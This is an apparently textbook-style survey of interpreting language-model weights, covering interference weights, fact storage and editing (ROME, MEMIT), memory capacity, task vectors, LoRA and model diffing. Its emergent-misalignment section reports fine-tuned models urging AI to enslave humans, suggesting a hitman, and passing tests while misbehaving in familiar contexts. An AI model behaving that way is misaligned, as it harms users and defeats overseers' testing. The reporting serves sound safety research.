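Even if we knew all of a model's features, shared directions would make its weights hard to interpret. If one unit writes the direction $w_i$ to the residual stream and another reads along $r_j$, the virtual weight between them (the direct effect of the first on the second) is $r_j \cdot w_i$.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and three features write to it: French text as (1, 0), Python code as (0, 1) and chess notation as (0.8, 0.6). Three neurons in the next layer read along the same directions, and each should respond to one feature. The virtual weights are:

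| | From French text | From Python code | From chess notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the French neuron | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| To the Python neuron | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| To the chess neuron | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

With a bias of −0.9, each neuron is active for its own feature and stays off when either of the others is on alone. The table also contains a weight of 0.8 from chess notation to the French neuron. If French and chess never occur together, setting this weight to 0 changes no output, even though the weight looks like a rule that chess promotes French. If they did occur together, the French neuron would receive 1.8 instead of 1, and its activation would be nine times as large as it should be.

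The ideal table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but that table has rank 3, and a product that passes through two dimensions has rank 2 at most, so some interference must remain. Removing the 0.8 would mean placing chess at right angles to French. In two dimensions, chess would then have to point along the Python direction or directly against it, which moves the interference to the Python neuron as a virtual weight of 1 or −1.

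### Interference weights in a trained transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026), looks for interference weights in a real but very small language model. The paper defines these as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The model is a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code, with 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation layers, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

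To get more readable units than the MLP's neurons, they trained a transcoder, a second network with sparse units that reproduces what the MLP outputs from what it receives. They added back the transcoder's remaining error separately, so that the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Its roughly 331 million virtual weights fall into six families:

| Path | Virtual weights (millions) |
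|---|---|
| Current token or position to output logit | 21 |
| Current token or position to transcoder feature | 21 |
| Transcoder feature to output logit | 17 |
| Earlier token or position, through an attention head, to output logit | 84 |
| Earlier token or position, through an attention head, to transcoder feature | 84 |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score | 105 |

For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Attention contributes most to "ely", and the MLP contributes most to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it is the only token that gets a fairly high score from every path.

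Turner and colleagues measure each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it, measured as a KL divergence and averaged over about 537 million tokens of text. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, this is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. The formula explains how a large weight can do almost nothing. When the source is on ($s = 1$), a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045 nats. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105 nats, over 20,000 times as much.

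Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For the same kind of weight, removal changes the loss on one token by

$$\ln\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", only the first term applies, and it is negative for any positive weight. Removing the weight would therefore lower the loss every time, but only slightly, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also plausible upper-case continuations.

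A weight's size is only sometimes a good guide to whether it is helpful. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text are helpful, and lead to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights lead to Arabic script.

Another feature is active on line breaks in blocks of code that declare one item after another. It depends little on where the line break occurs, even though its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. The positions also affect it through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The most effective weights explain the feature better, because they show that attention detects the surrounding code, while strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep the feature off unless the current token is a line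 break. This can be stated as a rule with two conditions, but looking at the largest weights one at a time would not reveal it.

### Pruning leaves a dense model

Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Further down, helpful and harmful weights are mixed together, and effectiveness cannot separate them. Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the least effective upwards and measured the loss on new text:

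| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

A rise of 0.07 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did much worse at every level. The model with 85% of its weights removed still has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Removing 99%, which leaves roughly as many weights as the original has parameters, badly hurt performance.

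A better way of choosing weights might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. If that holds for the whole model, well over 100 million weights improve its predictions at least slightly. The most helpful 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99% takes 13.6%, or about 45 million weights. These figures come from removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

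The harmful weights, by contrast, do little damage. In the sample, the helpful weights' total benefit was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. Interference hurts this model's readability much more than its predictions. The model was still improving when training stopped, so a fully trained one might have a different share of harmful weights.

### What this means for reading weights

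A large virtual weight is not enough evidence for a rule, and a small one may matter a great deal. Judging whether a weight matters requires knowing how often its source is active and which outputs are plausible at the time, and neither can be read from the weight alone. Reading weights therefore loses part of its appeal, which was that weights determine what the network does on every input, because effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over a particular collection of text. A weight that is irrelevant in that text could matter on unusual input, as the weight from chess to French would in a French article about chess. Anyone who presents a rule set made by deleting interference weights should therefore say which text it was tested on.

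Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient, and that it is more promising to find a better basis, meaning a different set of units between which to measure the weights. A model that is dense in one basis can be sparse in another. They suggest, for example, that tokens might be grouped by language or part of speech. Suppose that 1,000 tokens that end words each raise the probability of 1,500 tokens that begin new ones. Connecting the tokens individually takes 1.5 million virtual weights. Connecting them through one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word" takes 2,501, one for each token and one between the two units.

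Nobody has yet found such a basis for this model, and there may not be one that makes all of it sparse. The two measures could at least help researchers recognise a good basis, because most of the weights in it would be ineffective or harmful and could be discarded. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference if the parameters themselves are split into components, since the components would still pass information through the same narrow residual stream.

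## How facts are stored in the weights

A single fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, seems easier to read from the weights than a general regularity of language. It has one condition and one effect, and an experimenter can test whether the model can produce it, try to change it, and check whether the change damaged other facts.

### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. If $k_i$ is the vector of weights into neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector of weights out of it, the layer's output for an input $x$ is

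$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i + b$$

The activation measures how well the input matches the key $k_i$, and the layer sums the values $v_i$ weighted by these matches. This description restates the usual MLP formula, so its usefulness depends on what the keys and values contain.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, graduate students read the 25 sentence openings that activated it most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In lower layers, the openings often shared their last word, such as "substitutes", while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. It would have been useful to compare these neurons with random directions.

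The values were harder to read. Multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix shows which token it promotes most. In the lower ten layers, that token almost never matched the one that followed the neuron's strongest training example. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but very low for a lookup table.

A typical input also activated 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. Most predictions therefore came from a sum of many values, and a fact need not have its own neuron.

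### Three facts in four numbers

A matrix can store facts without giving any of them a separate neuron. In a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s, each fact is the outer product $u e^\top$ of a value $u$ and a key $e$. The memory is the sum of these products. As an example, we can store three facts in a 2 × 2 matrix:

| Landmark | Key | City | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | Seattle | (1, 0) |
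| Eiffel Tower | (0.6, 0.8) | Paris | (0, 1) |
| Colosseum | (−0.6, 0.8) | Rome | (−1, 0) |

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.8\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6 & -0.8\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

To recall a fact, we multiply $W$ by the landmark's key, then score each city by the inner product of the result with that city's value.

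| Landmark | Result | Seattle | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1.6, 0.6) | **1.6** | 0.6 | −1.6 |
| Eiffel Tower | (0.32, 1) | 0.32 | **1** | −0.32 |
| Colosseum | (−1.6, 0.28) | −1.6 | 0.28 | **1.6** |

The correct city always scores highest, but the stored facts interfere with one another through cross-talk. The Eiffel Tower should return (0, 1) but returns (0.32, 1) because its key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6, which adds 0.6 times the value for Seattle, and with the Colosseum's by 0.28, which adds 0.28 times the value for Rome.

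The top-left weight of 1.6 is the sum of 1 from the Space Needle fact and 0.6 from the Colosseum fact. We can still erase one fact by itself. If we subtract the Space Needle's outer product, Seattle and Paris tie at 0.6 for the Space Needle, and the other two landmarks still map to their cities.

However, we cannot tell from the four numbers alone which facts we put in. The matrix is also the sum of just two outer products, with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). To choose between these readings, we need to know which keys the matrix receives in use.

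### How many facts fit

Suppose a memory stores $N$ facts, and the keys and values are random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The right answer scores about 1. Each unrelated fact adds a product of two overlaps to a wrong answer's score, one between keys and one between values. Both overlaps are typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so their product is about $1/d$. These contributions partly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt N/d$. With 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, this cross-talk is typically around 0.1, small enough that even the highest-scoring of some 100 million wrong pairings is unlikely to outscore the right answer.

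Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the number of stored facts can grow in proportion to the number of parameters, $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. If the keys had to be at right angles, the limit would be $d$ facts, so letting them overlap makes room for more, although the overlap also causes cross-talk.

The proof in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) requires $d^2$ to be much larger than $N(\log N)^4$, which for 10,000 facts means well over 8,000 dimensions. In experiments, the $d^2$ that trained memories needed grew only as $N\log N$. The theorem also assumes that no two keys share an answer, and without this assumption the capacity can fall to about $d$. This is a serious restriction because many facts do share an answer, such as the locations of landmarks in Paris.

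Nichani and colleagues found that an MLP with $m$ hidden neurons has a capacity of about $md$. They also studied a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. It can do this perfectly if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights, so the task does not determine where the facts are stored.

Later experiments suggest that transformers use this freedom. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) used a score that is high only when a transformer takes its facts from the MLP rather than attention. Gated and ordinary MLPs needed almost the same number of parameters to reach 99% on this score. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), transformers that only had to answer correctly stored roughly two to eight times as many facts with the same number of parameters, apparently because attention weights helped.

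### Causal tracing

A trained language model has no list of keys and values to consult. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where it recalls a fact by running the model three times:

1. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all the activations.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
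3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the original activation at one token and layer, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. When the researchers held the MLPs there in their noisy state, restoring lower layers no longer helped much.

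"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

Tracing is a coarse method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that a single MLP layer contributes too little to restore the answer, so researchers usually restore ten neighbouring layers together. Tracing also measures where information passes through the activations and does not test any particular weight.

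### The ROME edit

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test the weights. ROME treats an MLP's second matrix, $W$, as an associative memory and writes one new fact into it.

The key $k_*$ is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over about 50 random preceding texts. An optimiser then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME changes the matrix to

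$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over many ordinary keys. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. Among all matrices that do so, it changes the outputs for ordinary keys least, measured by total squared change.

We can use this formula to move the Space Needle to Paris in the toy matrix. There $C$ is diagonal, with entries 1.72 and 1.28, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is (0, 1) − (1.6, 0.6) = (−1.6, 0.4). The update affects only the first column:

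$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -0.8\\1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle now returns Paris, and the other two landmarks still return the same cities as before. But Rome's lead over Paris for the Colosseum shrinks from 1.32 to 0.60, a change you would miss if you checked only the returned cities.

On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took its success as evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

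### Location barely predicts where editing works

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. ROME usually edits layer 6, although tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The correlation between tracing results and edit success in layer 6 was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

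ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Layer choice explained much less of the variance in these experiments, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Their explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large contribution towards "Paris" from one layer can outweigh contributions towards "Seattle" from several others. Even when an edit succeeds in erasing a fact from the model's output, it may only add something that cancels the old answer. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

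*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that a fact is stored in a single layer. It traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 when the prompt put it "in the middle of" a city, layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. This evidence comes from only a few prompts. In models that fill in masked words rather than write from left to right, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a stable site, where tracing effects were more concentrated for facts the model was confident about. A site can be stable on average even if the layer for a particular fact changes with the wording.

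Most of this work concerns simple facts with a subject, a relation and an answer. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that other kinds of learning may not be localised in the same way.

### What many edits do

In the toy example, one edit reduced the margin of a neighbouring fact. In language models, such damage can build up until the model no longer works. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (Anand, 2026) reports the results of making 1,000 edits in sequence with several methods. In three of five pairings of model and method, accuracy on a four-option exam fell to about chance, although the models still gave the new answers for the edited facts every time.

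MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers, lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exam accuracy only slightly, from 62.75% to 60.5%. But the edited model was worse at determining when to rely on a document instead of the facts stored in its weights, even for unedited facts. When it had to answer from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%.

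Anand then looked for the layer responsible. For each unedited fact, he measured how strongly the model preferred a document's answer to its own. MEMIT's changes to five layers together reduced the spread of these preferences by 38%. Applying one layer's changes alone altered the spread by at most 3%, while applying any four of the five reduced it by 15–21%. The effects of the five changes are not additive, so testing them only one at a time would have shown almost no effect.

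Newer methods do better, although results depend on the test. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MOSE, largely preserves a model's general abilities. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on free text instead of simple facts, and the edited model's accuracy on three language tasks fell to near zero within 500 edits. ManiEdit's own method stayed within 1–2% of the original model.

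Repeatedly editing a model's facts may weaken its general abilities by damaging the dominant singular directions of its weight matrices, the pairs of input and output directions along which a matrix has the strongest effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that repeated edits disrupted these directions as general abilities declined. Protecting the directions preserved much of the models' ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. This is some evidence that facts and general abilities share weights, and that an editing method can change the facts while partly protecting the abilities.

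### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure how much a model stores without knowing where it stores it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work, and a program chose the other attributes at random, so the number of bits needed to record them is known. A birth date, with 67,200 possibilities, takes about 16 bits, and all six attributes together take about 47.

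After seeing each fact 1,000 times, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, enough to hold one person's attributes in about 23 parameters. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models without any MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so models can store facts without MLPs, although ordinary language models may use MLPs to recall many facts.

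Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which have no pattern to learn. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 704 bits. They measured how many fewer bits were needed to write down the sequences with the model's help, and found a reduction of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

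| Study | Training data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies in varied wording | Attributes of each person | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Any saving in the length of those sequences | about 3.6 |

These figures measure different things. A model trained on biographies must connect a name to an attribute across many wordings, and the measure doesn't count the grammar and phrasing it also learns. For random sequences, the other measure counts every bit that makes the exact string more predictable, even if the model could never answer a question about it. The training procedures also differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the approach of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

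*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two main estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits and uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. The two estimates measure different quantities, so the range does not represent uncertainty about a single value. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of facts. Its weights take up 56 billion bits if each parameter is stored in 8 bits, so a complete list of the facts in a model filled to capacity would be at least a quarter as long as the weights.

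### Memorised text and the curvature of the loss

Facts fall between text a model recites word for word and skills it applies to new problems. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated these kinds of knowledge by how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction. It can be very high for one memorised passage, because a small change spoils the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so low curvature averaged over many passages is a sign that a direction matters for only a few of them. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in a million and 0 for the rest, its average is only 0.001, a thousandth of the average for a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage.

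To estimate the average for an MLP matrix $W$, the researchers collected the activations entering it and the gradients of the loss at its output. They found the principal directions of each, $a_j$ and $g_i$, with average squared sizes $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, and rewrote the matrix as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (g_i^\top W a_j)\, g_i a_j^\top$$

The estimated curvature along the piece $g_i a_j^\top$ is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. It is high when inputs often contain $a_j$ and the loss is sensitive to $g_i$. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total estimated curvature, and removed the rest.

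| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, exact recitation of passages from the training data fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may depend on memorised sums or on narrow directions for precise calculation, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

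The separation is imperfect, as the edit raised the model's loss on general text by about 0.18 nats. The researchers also used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. Removing small singular values, a simpler method that ignores curvature, suppressed recitation in this model about as well. The curvature-based edit did better in an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, where it cut the share of memorised wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. It also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 67.8% for the simpler method.

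### Does a fact have a place?

Each fact in the toy matrix can be removed separately, even when it shares weights with others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that hidden, separate stores of facts would undermine their argument, and a removable piece like this in a language model would be such a store. The capacity results show that transformers have room for these stores, but ROME does not show that transformers use them, because it can write in a new answer without finding the old one.

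Better evidence would come from removing a fact's piece from the unedited weights and finding that the model loses only that fact, under every wording. The curvature study comes closer to this than ROME does because it only removes existing pieces, but it removes many at once. Its results suggest that rare facts may depend on narrow directions that an editor might isolate, while common facts may rely more on directions shared with much other knowledge.

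The evidence so far suggests that recall of facts about named subjects typically happens in the middle-layer MLPs, at the last token of the name. It does not support a single layer or a separate set of weights for each fact. A fact can still be a clear rule, in which the subject and relation are the condition and the answer is the effect, but nobody can yet reliably read that rule from the weights without first querying the model.

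## How trained behaviours are stored in the weights

Besides facts, training gives a model dispositions, such as a polite tone, a habit of adding warnings or a tendency to mislead. A fact matters for questions about one subject, whereas a disposition can affect the answer to almost any question, so no single name could serve as its key. But developers often add dispositions by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Anyone trying to read the weights can then compare them before and after fine-tuning.

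### Adding and subtracting behaviours

Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the list of all a model's parameters before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the list afterwards. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference a task vector and apply it with a chosen strength $\lambda$:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau$$

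Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative $\lambda$ moves the weights in the opposite direction. One experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. It checked for side effects by measuring perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss.

| Change to the original model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
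|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tune on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtract the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Train to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not only its size. Task vectors can also be combined fairly well by addition. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks and added the task vectors in pairs. The combined models kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average. With all eight vectors added, the best model kept 91.2%.

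The vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, but this alone does not explain why they interfere so little. For example, the matrix changes $u_1a^\top$ and $u_2a^\top$ are at right angles whenever $u_1$ and $u_2$ are, yet both affect every input that overlaps with $a$. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute the success of task arithmetic to "weight disentanglement", meaning that each task vector changes the model's function mainly on inputs from its own task. This is a form of predictable combination, one of the five conditions for a rule set. But the parts being combined are whole tasks, and a task vector can be added or subtracted without knowing what any of its weights do.

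### Low-rank adapters

A task vector has as many entries as the model has parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the change much shorter to write down. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With a rank of 1, the change is proportional to an outer product $ba^\top$, so the adapter adds the direction $b$ to the layer's output in proportion to how much of the direction $a$ the input contains. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, the adapter has only 10,240 parameters, but they can change all 26 million entries of the matrix.

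A rank-1 adapter looks a little like a rule, with $a$ as the condition and $b$ as the effect. However, it has no threshold, so it acts to some degree on any input that is not at right angles to $a$. Its factors are also not unique, since doubling $b$ and halving $a$ gives the same weight change. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts each adapter to a standard form that removes this ambiguity. A network trained on these forms could classify what adapters were for and predict how well they performed, without running the language model.

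### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change behaviour far beyond its subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers, who first reported this effect in early 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

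The rate depends on the questions and the model. It was 6% on a list of 48 questions fixed in advance, while GPT-4.1 reached about 50% on the selected questions. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, nor did models fine-tuned on examples where the user had asked for the same insecure code, for instance to teach a class. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

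That control may not work in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time.

Turner, Soligo and others (2025) made smaller test cases. According to Betley and colleagues, Turner's group found the effect in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. It appeared even with a single rank-1 adapter. In a companion paper, Soligo, Turner and others (2025) found that removing a direction from the activations reduced the misaligned behaviour.

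### How small a broad disposition can be

A rank-1 adapter can produce a misaligned character only in combination with the original model, which already contains the knowledge needed to write malicious advice. The adapter therefore need not contain a complete description of that character. Similarly, changing a program's language setting from English to French can alter every menu, although the French text is stored elsewhere.

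Nadaf's experiments support this reading. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model process the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations defined a small subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones. When he removed the shared part from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. But removing the shared part also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not isolate what makes misalignment broad. Editing the weights after training left the disposition in place, so knowing a direction in the activations was not enough to find the responsible weights.

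Training may pick the broad solution over a narrow one that also fits the data because the broad solution achieves a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found both advantages, and different fine-tuned models converged on the same direction for the broad solution. A model could still learn the narrow solution if the loss included a KL divergence penalty. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread more widely on tasks the model had already learned well, possibly because such tasks use computations shared between subjects, as in Hinton's example of the chimpanzee that likes onions.

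The small size of LoRA adapters may also push training towards broad changes, as the research organisation FAR.AI suggests in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* This can't be the whole explanation, because *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that two GPT models became less aligned after all their weights were fine-tuned.

A behaviour that can be trained with a small adapter may not correspond to a natural component of the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite an earlier result on a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same. Training achieved 90% of the benefit of full fine-tuning by adjusting only 200 numbers, each of which moved the model's weights along a random direction. If random directions are enough, the small size of a change does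 not show that the model has a matching component. For misalignment, better evidence of such a component is that separate training runs converge on one direction.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment almost at once and to protect it afterwards. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. They also tracked the direction of a rank-1 adapter. It turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, so a turn in the adapter's direction was not a reliable sign of a change in behaviour.

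### Traces of narrow training

If a developer publishes a fine-tuned model but not its training data, testing the model's answers may not be enough to find out what changed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its training data.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead of weights. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret the average, they inserted it into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a word, and checked which words the model predicted. For a model that had come to favour cats after training on lists of numbers, these included "cat", "tiger"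 and "kitty". When they added the difference to the activations during text generation, the model produced text similar to the fine-tuning data.

An AI agent that had these results and could give the models five prompts identified the general aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Specific details were harder to identify, and the agent with the results got most of them right for only 30% of the models.

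The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes regardless of the text. Replacing this part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's raised the loss on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, lowered it on ordinary text. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning made the agents fail, and training a model to chat left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to very uniform training data, and the method would probably do much worse on a typical commercial model.

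Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model asked to describe how two models' outputs differ did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### Models that describe their own weight changes

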